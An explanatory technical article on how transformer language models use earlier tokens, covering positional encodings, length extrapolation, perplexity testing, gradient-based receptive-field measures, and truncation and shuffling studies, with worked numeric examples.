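# Receptive-field analysis of positional encodings: which earlier tokens a language model uses, and what happens beyond its training length

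## How a language model sees earlier tokens, and what "longer than training" means

Receptive-field analysis measures which parts of an input influence a neural network's output. Researchers developed it mainly for networks that process images, where the receptive field is the region of the image that contributes most to an output. In a language model, the receptive field is how far back in the text words affect the prediction of what comes next. *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2022; ACL, July 2023) applies this analysis to transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, to explain why some keep working on texts longer than any in their training while others fail almost at once.

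### Next-token prediction and attention

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and uses the embeddings to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a sentence, it picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call this left-to-right setting causal or autoregressive language modelling.

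Attention is the only step at which tokens exchange information. The rest of the network processes each position separately, so an earlier token can affect a later prediction only through attention. In the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced with the transformer, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The softmax function turns the scores into weights: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

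Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d.

The causal mask prevents a prediction from depending on the tokens it is meant to predict. It sets the score between each query and every later key to minus infinity, which becomes a weight of zero after exponentiation. One pass over L tokens therefore yields L predictions at once, the first based on one token and the last on all L. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) note in *Train Short, Test Long* that the average prediction has (L + 1)/2 tokens of context, which causes problems in tests on long inputs.

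Each layer of a transformer runs several attention computations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. The models of Chi and colleagues have 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head works with vectors of 64 numbers. Stacking layers affects the receptive field because a token's vector in the second layer already contains information from the tokens it attended to in the first. An earlier token can therefore influence a later one through intermediate tokens, and the attention weights of a single layer do not determine which tokens affect the output.

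### A four-token example

Suppose the input is "The dog chased its" and the model must predict the next token, perhaps "tail". The last token, "its", has the query (2, 0, 1, 1). The numbers are invented, and each vector has 4 entries, so √d is 2. The last three columns add a distance bias, explained below.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Score (÷ 2) | Weight | Bias | Score with bias | Weight with bias |
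|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 7% | −1.5 | −1.5 | 3% |
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 53% | −1 | 1 | 37% |
| chased | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 20% | −0.5 | 0.5 | 23% |
| its | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 20% | 0 | 1 | 37% |

Exponentiating the scores 0, 2, 1 and 1 gives 1, 7.39, 2.72 and 2.72, which add up to 13.83. "Dog" therefore gets 7.39 / 13.83, or 53%, of the attention weight. If the values were the single numbers 1, 5, 2 and 0, the head would output about 3.1, most of it from "dog".

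A distance bias is a number added to each score that depends only on how far apart the two tokens are. *Exploring Transformer Extrapolation* (2023) writes attention with such a bias as softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M + P)V, where M is the causal mask and P contains the biases. In the table, P subtracts 0.5 per token of distance. With the tokens' contents unchanged, this lowers the weight on "dog" from 53% to 37%, level with "its", and the output from 3.1 to 2.3. With a penalty of 3 per token, "its" would get 95% of the weight and "dog" less than 1%. A strong enough bias works much like a mask, and a bias of minus infinity beyond some distance is exactly a mask.

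Papers differ in where they apply the bias, which matters when comparing them. Press and colleagues, whose ALiBi method uses a linear penalty of this kind, add it after dividing by √d, as the table does. Chi and colleagues' printed equations subtract it before the division, which, read literally, would make it eight times weaker when d is 64.

### Absolute and relative positions

Plain attention does not record word order. If the words before "its" are reordered to "chased dog The", this head returns the same sum, because each key's score does not depend on its position. (The causal mask does give deeper layers some information about position, since earlier tokens have fewer others to attend to.) Transformers therefore usually use a positional encoding. *Length Extrapolation of Transformers*, a survey by Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2023), divides the many designs into absolute and relative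 encodings. An absolute encoding gives each position its own vector and combines it with the token's embedding, so the model receives "dog, at position 2". A relative encoding leaves the embeddings unchanged and adjusts attention, usually in every layer, according to the distance between two tokens. A distance bias is the simplest case.

If a model is trained on texts of up to 512 tokens, a learned table of absolute positions has no entry for position 513. An absolute encoding computed from a formula does have one, but the model was never trained with it. With a relative encoding, most pairs of tokens in a longer text are still at distances that occurred in training. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) isolates the effect in a single attention head on a small artificial task. Accuracy stays near perfect well past the training lengths with a rotary encoding,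 which is relative, but drops to near chance at the first unseen length with learned absolute positions.

That result does not carry over to every larger model, since a longer text contains tokens that are farther apart than any in training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained models of 345 million parameters on contexts of 8K tokens and tested whether they could retrieve a fact planted in a longer text. One architecture scored 100% at 8K and 0% at 16K with a rotary encoding, but still scored 99% at 512K with a modified rotary encoding.

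### Perplexity, and what counts as coping with length

The usual measure of prediction is perplexity. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the negative logarithms, and exponentiate:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

where T is the number of tokens scored. If a model gave the two correct tokens of a short test probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given 1/4 both times. Lower is better and 1 is perfect. The scale depends heavily on the text. One design that Chi and colleagues trained scored 2.83 on computer code, 5.25 on scientific papers and 22.8 on web pages, so comparisons make sense only within one dataset. Definitions vary a little too: the formula in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) stops at the average of the negative logarithms and still calls the result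 perplexity.

The training length, L_tr, is the longest sequence, in tokens, that the model received in training. The evaluation length, L_ex, is the number of tokens it receives in a test. Length extrapolation means keeping perplexity as low at L_ex > L_tr as it was at L_tr. A model can succeed at this at one length and fail at a longer one. In *Jet-Long*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with a training window of 32K tokens, on books. Its perplexity was 12.49 after 32K tokens of context, 12.60 after 64K, 17.99 after 96K and 71.00 after 128K. The model therefore extrapolates to twice its training window but fails badly at four times that window.

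Length generalisation is a stronger requirement than steady perplexity, because a model can keep its perplexity steady on ordinary prose while ignoring most of a long input, but it will get a sum wrong if it ignores digits. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) defines length generalisation as training on inputs of length at most L and solving problems longer than L. In a typical case, from *The Imitation Game* (2025), a model learns addition on numbers of 10 to 30 digits and then has to add numbers of 30 to 50 digits. Length need not be measured in tokens, and *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) instead counts the steps that a problem takes. The terms are used loosely. Hu and colleagues use "length extrapolation" for finding planted facts, which is closer to length generalisation by the definitions above.

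### Why train short and test long

The attention formula doesn't fix the number of tokens, and the learned matrices have the same size whatever the input length. A transformer can therefore process texts longer than those it was trained on if its positional encoding can supply values for the new positions. This is useful because training on long texts takes much more computation. Each query is compared with every earlier key, and Vaswani and colleagues put the work per layer at n²·d operations for n tokens with vectors of size d, so doubling the length quadruples the attention work per sequence. Tang and colleagues point out that better software has reduced memory growth to linear, but the computation remains quadratic. Testing also takes less memory than training because the machine doesn't have to store the intermediate results used to compute gradients.

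Training time grows more slowly than the square of sequence length when sequences are short and the rest of the network takes most of the time. When Press and colleagues went from 512 to 3,072 tokens, a sixfold increase, training speed fell by a little under half, from 28,500 to 15,300 words per second. Attention takes a larger share of the time at present-day lengths. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a language model whose developers lengthened its training sequences from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens in four steps and halved the number of sequences per batch at each doubling. Each of the longest sequences contains about a thousand times as many query–key pairs as one of the shortest. Even with 32 times fewer sequences per batch, the attention work per batch grows about 32-fold if every token may attend to all earlier ones. The developers avoided part of that increase by masking attention between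 unrelated documents in the same sequence.

Long documents are also scarce, so most training happens at modest lengths. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) reports that models consume over 95% of their pre-training tokens in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer. Llama 3 processed 15.6 trillion of its roughly 16.4 trillion tokens at that length. DeepSeek-V3 processed 14.8 trillion tokens at a length of 4,096, then only about 126 billion in the stage that extended its context. The training length of such a model is the length of its final stage, even though the model processed most of its tokens in shorter sequences.

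### Two ways of testing, and how they disagree

Perplexity at length L_ex can be measured with little compute by cutting the test text into separate pieces of L_ex tokens and scoring every token in each piece. Tokens near the start of a piece have almost no context, so the model predicts them badly, which raises the average perplexity. Press and colleagues call this the early token curse and point out that 10% of predictions in 1,000-token pieces have 100 tokens of context or less, compared with 5% in 2,000-token pieces. Longer pieces therefore give lower perplexity even if the model makes no use of tokens further back than its training length.

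The effect is large in their own results. An ALiBi model with a training length of 512 had a perplexity of 19.73 on separate pieces of 512 tokens and 18.40 on pieces of 3,072, which looks like a clear gain from extra context. When they instead slid the window forward one token at a time, so that nearly every prediction had a full window behind it, the same model had a perplexity of 17.98 at 512 and 18.30 at 3,072, so the longer window was slightly worse.

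Testing on separate pieces can also make a failure look less severe. A model with the same training length and sinusoidal encoding, the absolute scheme of the original transformer, had a perplexity of about 44 on pieces of 1,012 tokens but 204 with a sliding window of 1,024. About half of the predictions in each piece had no more than 512 tokens before them, and these better predictions lowered the overall perplexity.

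Chi and colleagues take 1,000 segments of text, each longer than the training length, and score only the last token of each. They vary how many of the preceding tokens the model receives, from one up to the whole segment. Since the 1,000 scored tokens never change, any difference in perplexity between two lengths must come from the added context. The protocol takes a lot of compute, because each pass through the model yields only one score, and the sample is small. On web text, their results for one design spread by 3.3 around a mean of 22.8 over five random seeds, so small differences between designs are hard to trust. Comparisons between lengths for one model are more reliable, because they use the same scored tokens.

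Even in a clean test, perplexity may hold steady at 8,192 tokens either because the model uses the whole text or because tokens more than a few hundred back no longer affect its predictions. Press and colleagues suspected the second explanation when their own models' sliding-window scores stayed flat. Perplexity alone cannot distinguish the two, so we also need to measure which of the available tokens change the prediction, and whether those tokens change once the input is longer than the training length. Chi and colleagues measure which tokens matter with the empirical receptive field, the number of most recent tokens that account for nearly all of the measured influence.

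## Measuring the receptive field with gradients

The gradient method comes from work on image recognition. A convolutional network, the standard design for images before transformers, computes each value in a layer from a small square of neighbouring values in the layer below. With 3×3 squares, a value in the first layer depends on 3×3 pixels, one in the second on 5×5 and one in the tenth on 21×21. This region is the theoretical receptive field (TRF), and pixels outside it cannot affect the output. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that most of the TRF has little effect on the output. They defined the effective receptive field (ERF) as the part whose pixels have a non-negligible effect, and found that it lies in the middle of the TRF. Language-model researchers call the same idea the empirical receptive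 field, also abbreviated ERF.

Luo and colleagues measured a pixel's effect by the partial derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, which is the rate at which the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. Neural-network software already computes such derivatives in training by working backwards through the layers from the error. Luo and colleagues started from the output instead, setting the gradient to 1 at the central output value and 0 at all the others, and passed this signal back to the pixels. In a network with nonlinear steps, the result differs from image to image, so they averaged it over many inputs.

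### Why central pixels count more

A central pixel can affect the output through many more paths, or chains of intermediate values, than a pixel at the edge, which has very few. Suppose the input is a row of pixels and each value in the network is the sum of two neighbours in the layer below. After four layers, the output depends on five pixels, which have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths to it. In this network, the derivative of the output with respect to a pixel equals that pixel's number of paths. After ten layers, the output depends on 11 pixels. The middle pixel has 252 paths, each end pixel has one, and the middle five pixels together have 89% of the total.

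These numbers are binomial coefficients, which approach a bell curve as layers accumulate. For n layers that each sum k neighbours, the curve has a standard deviation of

√( n(k² − 1) / 12 )

while the theoretical field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. With k = 3, ten layers give a standard deviation of 2.6 in a field of 21 pixels, and forty layers give 5.2 in a field of 81. Four times the depth doubles the effective field and almost quadruples the theoretical one, so the fraction of the field that matters shrinks as the network gets deeper.

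The derivation extends to random weights, and to common nonlinearities under some extra independence assumptions. In simulations, Luo and colleagues found that the effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56 (predicted 0.5), and its share of the theoretical field shrank as depth to the power −0.43 (predicted −0.5). They chose to count a pixel's gradient as non-negligible if it exceeded 4.55% of the central pixel's. They describe this cut-off as two standard deviations, but a bell curve falls to 4.55% of its peak at about 2.5.

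Training enlarges the effective field, but it stays smaller than the theoretical one. In a network that labels the parts of street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, and the effective field grew from about 100 pixels before training to about 150 after. Luo and colleagues regarded this as a defect, because labelling a scene requires a wide view, and they suggested ways to enlarge the field. Chi and colleagues applied the same measurement to language models and recommended the opposite, because they concluded that a limited field is what allows a transformer to extrapolate.

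### From pixels to tokens

In a transformer with ordinary attention, every earlier token can influence the prediction through a single layer, so the theoretical receptive field is the whole input, however long. Finding out which part the model uses requires measurement.

The path-counting argument also gives a different result for text. Suppose each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, with no shortcut connections to carry its own vector forward. With four tokens and two layers, the first token supplies 52% of the last token's final vector, the second 27%, the third 15% and the last 6%. Early tokens contribute more because every later token can attend to them and pass their information on. If recent tokens dominate in a real language model, its trained weights or distance bias must be the cause.

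Chi and colleagues measure the field in six steps:

1. Give the model a text of 2,048 tokens, four times the training length of 512, and compute its prediction of the next token.
2. Differentiate the prediction with respect to each token's embedding. The result for token m is a vector gₘ with as many entries as the embedding, 768 in these models.
3. Take the length of each vector, ‖gₘ‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
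4. Divide it by the sum of the lengths for all tokens, sₘ = ‖gₘ‖ / Σₙ‖gₙ‖. The shares sₘ add up to 1.
5. Add up the shares from the latest token backwards. The running total cₘ = sₘ + sₘ₊₁ + … + s_L, where L is the number of tokens, is the cumulative normalized gradient.
6. Find where the running total passes 0.99, and count the tokens from there to the end.

The same steps for the six tokens "Yesterday the dog chased its own", with invented gradient norms, look like this:

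| Position m | Token | Norm ‖gₘ‖ | Share sₘ | Running total cₘ | Tokens included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yesterday | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 6 |
| 2 | the | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.998 | 5 |
| 3 | dog | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.992 | 4 |
| 4 | chased | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.980 | 3 |
| 5 | its | 2.00 | 0.200 | 0.900 | 2 |
| 6 | own | 7.00 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1 |

The norms add up to 10. The running total first passes 0.99 at "dog", so the ERF is four tokens.

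Read literally, the published definition, ERF = min{m : cₘ > 0.99}, gives 1 for every model and every text, because c₁ is always 1. Chi and colleagues report a number of recent tokens. Since the running total falls as m rises, that number is L − max{m : cₘ > 0.99} + 1 in the same notation, which is 6 − 3 + 1 = 4 in the example.

The reported values are 768, 1,024, 1,536 and 2,048. All are multiples of 256, so they were probably read off a plotted curve or a coarse grid, and small differences between models would not show. The procedure cannot return more than 2,048, because the model received at most that many tokens, so a reported 2,048 means "2,048 or more".

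In an earlier draft of the paper, *Receptive Field Alignment Enables Transformer Length Extrapolation* (2022), Chi, Fan and Rudnicky defined the ERF as a share of the gradient instead of a number of tokens. They set it at 0.89 for one model because that model was the last in the series to extrapolate well. A threshold that depends on which models succeed can't be independent evidence of why they succeed, so later fixing it at 0.99 for every model was an improvement.

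*Exploring Transformer Extrapolation* defines ERF differently, as the smallest window of recent tokens that holds all but a small fraction ε of the attention weight. This definition uses no gradients and describes attention in one place, not the route through all the layers, so its values are not interchangeable with those from the gradient definition. In the previous section's four-token example with a distance bias, the last three tokens held 97% of the weight, so this ERF is three tokens at ε = 5% and four at ε = 1%.

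### Which number to differentiate

A prediction consists of many probabilities, but a gradient measures the change in a single number. Chi and colleagues write only that they differentiate "the prediction of the next token", without saying whether that means the probability of the correct token, its logarithm, its logit (the raw score before the softmax), or something else. They also don't say how many texts they used for each curve or how they averaged over them. The 1,000 segments in their paper are for the perplexity test, and the paper links no code for the gradient step.

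*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) instead uses the gradient of the log-probability of the token that actually came next, for 16 models. It computes a fuller measure, the effect of each input token on every logit, for only one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, because of the computation required. Even the fuller measure agreed only moderately, at 0.64, with a measure based on how much attention each token receives.

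*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) instead sums the logits over the whole vocabulary and averages the sum over the last 20 positions. This is an odd choice, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit greatly changes the sum without changing any probability. An input token can also change the prediction without changing the sum, for example by raising one logit by 1 and lowering another by 1. The sum can still be useful if tokens that affect the network usually change both the sum and the prediction, but that is an additional assumption.

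The order of averaging can matter just as much. Suppose the gradient norms in one text add up to 9.9, all from recent tokens, and those in a second text add up to 0.1, half from recent tokens and half from distant ones. If we convert each text to shares and then average, distant tokens get 25%. If we add the raw norms first and then convert, they get 0.05 out of 10, or 0.5%, which is below the 1% that the threshold discards. The same gradients would therefore give a long receptive field with the first method and a short one with the second. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* converts to shares first. Nobody can reproduce Chi and colleagues' curves exactly without knowing which method they used, but comparisons between their own models should still hold if they treated all of them alike.

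### Testing the measure

In *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning and Natural Language Length Extrapolation*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) checked the measure on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so all bits matter equally and the running total should climb in a straight line. It did so for their transformer, RegularGPT. After training on strings of 40 bits, RegularGPT's best configuration was also always correct on strings of 41 to 500. On ordinary web text, the same design's gradients were concentrated on recent tokens.

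So the measure doesn't necessarily favour recent tokens, though this is a fairly easy test. In the best configuration, each layer combines pairs of positions, and every bit has exactly one path to the output. Luo and colleagues' reasoning implies that this wiring alone would favour an even profile, whatever the network had learned.

A more serious difficulty is that a gradient describes only small changes. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* gives the relevant bound. If a token's embedding moves by Δe, the output s changes by at most

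‖∂s/∂e‖ · ‖Δe‖

plus terms that grow with the square of the move. For a tiny move those extra terms vanish. Replacing one word with another is a large move, and then they may be most of the change.

A gradient can be close to zero even for a token that the output depends on almost entirely. Suppose the output is σ(20x − 10) + 0.01y, where x and y are 1 if their tokens are present and 0 if they are absent. The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. With both tokens present, the derivative is about 0.0009 for x and 0.01 for y, so it is about eleven times larger for y. Yet removing x lowers the output from 1.01 to 0.01, while removing y lowers it only to 1.00.

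Attention weights saturate in the same way. The derivative of an attention weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w), which is 0.25 when w is 0.5 and about 0.01 when w is 0.99. A token that the model copies still has a gradient through its value vector, but a token that only helps the model find the right place may have almost no gradient once attention has settled there. Convolutional networks can have an extreme version of this problem. Many use a nonlinearity that outputs exactly zero for about half of its inputs, and Luo and colleagues note that the entire gradient is zero if this happens at the output pixel.

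Taking the norm also discards the sign, so a token that makes the correct word less likely counts the same as one that makes it more likely. A long receptive field may therefore consist partly of tokens that make the model's predictions worse. This matters for length extrapolation, where the concern is that extra tokens confuse the model.

The threshold also has a large effect on the ERF. In the six-token example, the ERF is three tokens at 0.95, four at 0.99 and six at 0.999. With long inputs, many small gradients can together increase the ERF substantially. Suppose the latest 512 of 2,048 tokens hold 98.5% of the total and the other 1,536 share the remaining 1.5% equally. The ERF at 0.99 is then about 1,024 tokens, although each distant token has only about 1/200 of the influence of an average recent one. At 0.98, the ERF would be no more than 512.

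The ERF also depends on how much text the model receives. If the small gradients continued at the same size through 8,192 tokens, the ERF would be about 7,100, even though the model would treat each token the same way as before. A strong distance bias prevents this by pushing distant gradients towards zero, but a weak one may not, so the whole gradient curve is more informative than the ERF alone.

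Finally, some models already predict poorly at 2,048 tokens, so gradients measured there show which tokens influence a bad prediction. For example, the 2022 draft includes a version of ALiBi with weakened distance penalties, whose perplexity on scientific papers was 5.70 with 512 tokens and 94.4 with 2,048. Measuring at 512 tokens would avoid this problem, but it would also cap the ERF at 512, so it couldn't show whether the model would use more.

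That complicates the main use of the ERF, the coverage rule, under which a model is expected to extrapolate when its training length is at least as long as its ERF. Unfamiliar distances may both raise a model's perplexity and lengthen its ERF. Part of the match between the two could then come from measuring both on the same overlong input. An ERF that grows with the failure still helps diagnose it, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the failure.

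### A recent use: mask tokens in diffusion models

Researchers still use normalized gradients to find out which tokens influence a model. Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Masks Can Be Distracting*, applied them to masked diffusion language models. Instead of writing from left to right, these models fill in special mask tokens using the text on both sides. To generate a long answer, the user has to append many masks, and Piskorz and colleagues suspected that these reduce the influence of the real text.

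They built 16 tasks with one-token answers, such as picking the adjective out of three words. Each prompt had 10 worked examples of the right task and 40 of an irrelevant one, in random order, so the model had to use the whole prompt. They added 50 masks after the question and took the gradient of the predicted answer's logit with respect to every input embedding. They used 30 random orderings of the examples and 20 test questions per task.

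The table gives the average normalized gradient per token for the Base and Instruct versions of two models. Base versions have had only general training, and Instruct versions have had further training to follow instructions. The last column gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the researchers appended extra masks in a separate test.

| Model | Added masks | Nearest 50 ordinary tokens | All ordinary tokens | Accuracy lost |
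|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-Base | 0.282 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 6 |
| Dream-Instruct | 0.144 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 8 |
| LLaDA-Base | 0.234 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 23 |
| LLaDA-Instruct | 0.220 | 0.057 | 0.017 | 27 |

Piskorz and colleagues subtract the smallest gradient from each gradient and divide by the range, so the least influential token scores 0 and the most influential scores 1. A value of 0.282 means that an average mask's gradient is 28% of the way from the smallest to the largest. The scores are not shares of a total, and they cannot be converted into an ERF. Comparisons between models are also less reliable because one token with a very large gradient would lower the other tokens' scores.

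Within each model, the gradients for masks are about 8 to 56 times as large as those for ordinary tokens. This matches LLaDA's behaviour, as its accuracy fell by 23 and 27 points with extra masks but by only 3 and 10 points when the researchers appended a run of full stops instead. But the gradients do not match Dream's behaviour, because Dream-Base had the largest mask gradients of the four models and lost the least accuracy. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference, since Dream started from the weights of an ordinary left-to-right model and LLaDA learned with masks from the beginning.

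The gradients and the accuracy also varied differently with position. As the researchers moved the relevant examples further from the question, the diffusion models' accuracy mostly fell steadily. The gradients were U-shaped, with high values for the examples nearest the question and for the earliest ones. The number of recent tokens needed to reach 99% is a poor measure of such a profile, because it includes the whole middle of the prompt as well as the start. It is close to the full prompt length even if the middle has little effect.

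## Checking the answer by removing or scrambling tokens

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a token's embedding. Researchers can also delete, shuffle or replace tokens and compare the model's predictions before and after. This measures the effect of a large change directly instead of estimating it from the gradient, but each change requires another run of the model.

### Adding context until the prediction settles

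The simplest change is to cut off the beginning of the text. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, did this with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and compresses everything so far into a fixed-size state. They gave a trained model only the last n tokens before each word and compared its loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct word) with its loss on the full text. Perplexity, the exponential of this loss, came within about 1% of its full-context value at 150 tokens on newspaper text and at 250 on Wikipedia. Changing the model's size or training settings changed its perplexity but not this distance. The distance depended much more on the word being predicted. The last 10 tokens were enough for determiners such as "the", while rare words needed more than 200.

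In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) ran the same test on the Routing Transformer, which has 490 million parameters and accepts 8,192 tokens. On books, its perplexity stopped falling at about 2,000 tokens of context. Predictions kept improving beyond that for some tokens, notably words that had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens back, which the model could copy. For rare tokens, perplexity fell from about 1,200 with 2,000 tokens of context to 1,180 with 5,000, then rose back to 1,200 with longer contexts, so the most distant text may have made the model's predictions worse.

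These results are averages over many predictions. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, adapted truncation to single predictions. They predict the same token from the last 1 token, the last 2, and so on up to 1,023, and compare each prediction with the one from the longest context:

D(c) = Σ_w p_max(w) · log( p_max(w) / p_c(w) )

Here p_c(w) is the probability of word w given the last c tokens, p_max(w) is its probability given all 1,023, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the shorter context gives the same probabilities. It includes every possible next word because the word that actually came next may be only one of several reasonable continuations.

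The importance of the token c places back is then D(c − 1) − D(c). If D is 2.0 with nine tokens and 0.5 with ten, the tenth token back scores 1.5. The score depends on the text that follows the token, so a distant word that only repeats something nearer scores about zero. The method needs no access to the model's internals. One run over a segment gives a prediction at every position in it, so a document of N tokens takes about N runs in total, rather than N for each context length.

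Cífka and Liutkus applied this to two versions of GPT-2 and to GPT-J, with eight documents totalling 20,672 tokens. Most of the improvement in prediction came from increasing the context from 8 tokens to 256. Proper nouns were an exception. They were the hardest to predict from a short context, but became easier than common nouns at 162 tokens and kept improving.

More recent models give similar results when the test checks only whether the model predicts the right word. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B on texts of up to 7,000 tokens. They kept only the positions where the model predicted the actual next token with a lead of at least 20 percentage points, then looked for the shortest context that gave the same result. For 75–80% of these positions, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. This method favours short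 contexts because it leaves out positions where the model was wrong or unsure, and it stops at the first length that works even if a longer one would fail. When Vakilian and colleagues instead required the whole probability distribution to stay close to that from the full context, more positions needed long contexts.

They also hid the distant tokens with an attention mask instead of deleting them. Deleting the start of a text gives every remaining token a new absolute position, so with an absolute encoding, a changed prediction could come from either the missing tokens or the new positions.

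Later models also use text much further back than the Routing Transformer did. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* gives results for six books and three models with windows of 100K tokens or more. For one of them, Yi-6B-200K, the average negative log-probability fell at every doubling of context, from 2.105 with 2K tokens to 2.015 with 64K, which reduced perplexity by about 9%. Each doubling made 40–55% of tokens more likely and 35–46% less likely. Part of the average gain may not come from information in the text, because longer inputs also made the models more confident, whether or not their top guess was right.

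### Shuffling and replacing distant words

Truncation cannot show what a model gets from distant text, such as whether it follows an argument or only picks up the topic. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore gave an LSTM 300 tokens of context and shuffled parts of it. Shuffling a 20-token stretch raised the loss noticeably only if the stretch lay within the last 20 tokens, and shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect. Replacing those distant words with random text raised the loss. Beyond 50 tokens, the LSTM was therefore sensitive to which words appeared but not to their order.

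Sun and colleagues found even less sensitivity in the Routing Transformer. Shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 of its 8,000 context tokens barely changed overall perplexity as long as the last 2,000 stayed intact. Shuffling distant text even lowered perplexity slightly. The researchers also pasted a copy of the passage to be predicted into the earlier text. Perplexity was very low if the copy lay within the last 512 tokens, but the benefit disappeared beyond 2,000.

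The model sometimes used distant text precisely, even though the averages didn't show it. In one novel, the model had to predict "V" after "Chapter", and the previous heading, "Chapter IV", was 2,300 tokens back. Changing that heading to "Chapter V" raised the loss on the predicted "V" by more than 10, so its probability fell by a factor of over 20,000.

Not all transformers share those models' insensitivity to distant order. The best model that Hu and colleagues tested in 2026 retrieved facts from texts of 512K tokens, which requires using distant text precisely. Sun and Hsieh (2025), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, perturbed contexts of several thousand tokens and measured how much models' internal vectors changed. They found that models with similar perplexity could perform very differently on other tasks, and that differences in how their vectors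 reflected distant content could explain this.

### Retraining on damaged context

Scrambling a trained model's input removes information and also gives the model text unlike any in its training. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledged this and treated their measured losses as upper bounds. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, separated the two effects by training a new model on each kind of damaged text.

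Their models had the GPT-2 architecture and learned from 103 million words of Wikipedia. Each received 512 tokens of damaged context, followed by up to 512 tokens of ordinary text. O'Connor and Andreas compared its loss with that of a model trained on intact context and that of a model trained without the extra 512 tokens:

information removed = (L_damaged − L_intact) / (L_none − L_intact)

A result of 0 means the damage did not worsen the model's predictions, and 1 means the damaged text helped no more than having no text. The result was computed separately for predictions soon after the damaged text and for those further on.

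| Damage to the 512 distant tokens | Next 256 tokens | Following 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Substitute the 512 tokens before them | 55% | 69% |

The order of words within a short phrase mattered much less than which words occurred near each other. An earlier passage from the same article was a poor substitute for the right one (last row), so distant text does more than indicate the topic. Deleting everything except nouns removed only 20% of the information for the nearer predictions. For the more distant predictions, keeping only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) gave better results than the intact text. Since deleting words cannot add information, O'Connor and Andreas suspect that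 the deletion reduced overfitting.

These are percentages of a small gain. Increasing the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%, so losing 84% of a gain of that size would raise perplexity by about 3.5%.

O'Connor and Andreas also damaged the input of a model trained on intact text. Deleting classes of words did much more harm to this model than to models retrained on the damaged text. Retraining measures how much a transformer could learn to get from distant words, while damaging a trained model's input measures how that particular model responds to the change. The second test is closer to the problem of length extrapolation.

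How much distant text helps also depends on the kind of text. Hutchins, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *Block-Recurrent Transformers*, trained separate models with attention windows of 512 and 2,048 tokens. The longer window lowered perplexity by about 3% on books, 9% on mathematics papers and 13% on code. A receptive field measured on books may therefore be a poor predictor of the same model's behaviour on code.

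### The few tokens that need distant text

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, used truncation to find the individual tokens that depend on distant text. They compute each token's probability twice, once from the whole preceding text and once from the last K tokens, and take the long–short difference:

LSD(x) = log p(x | all preceding text) − log p(x | last K tokens)

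Fang and colleagues first checked this on a retrieval test where they knew which tokens held the answer. Most answer tokens had a difference above 2, and most others were below 0.5. Some of the others also had a large difference because they were very unlikely with a short context and still unlikely with a long one. To exclude these, they also required log p(x | all preceding text) to exceed −2. A "key token" is therefore at least 7.4 times as likely with the full text as with the short context, and has a probability of at least 13.5% with the full text. The two conditions identified the answer tokens with 98.2% accuracy.

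In government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a difference above 2. This is compatible with the finding that about half of tokens benefit from a doubled context, because that count included every improvement, however small.

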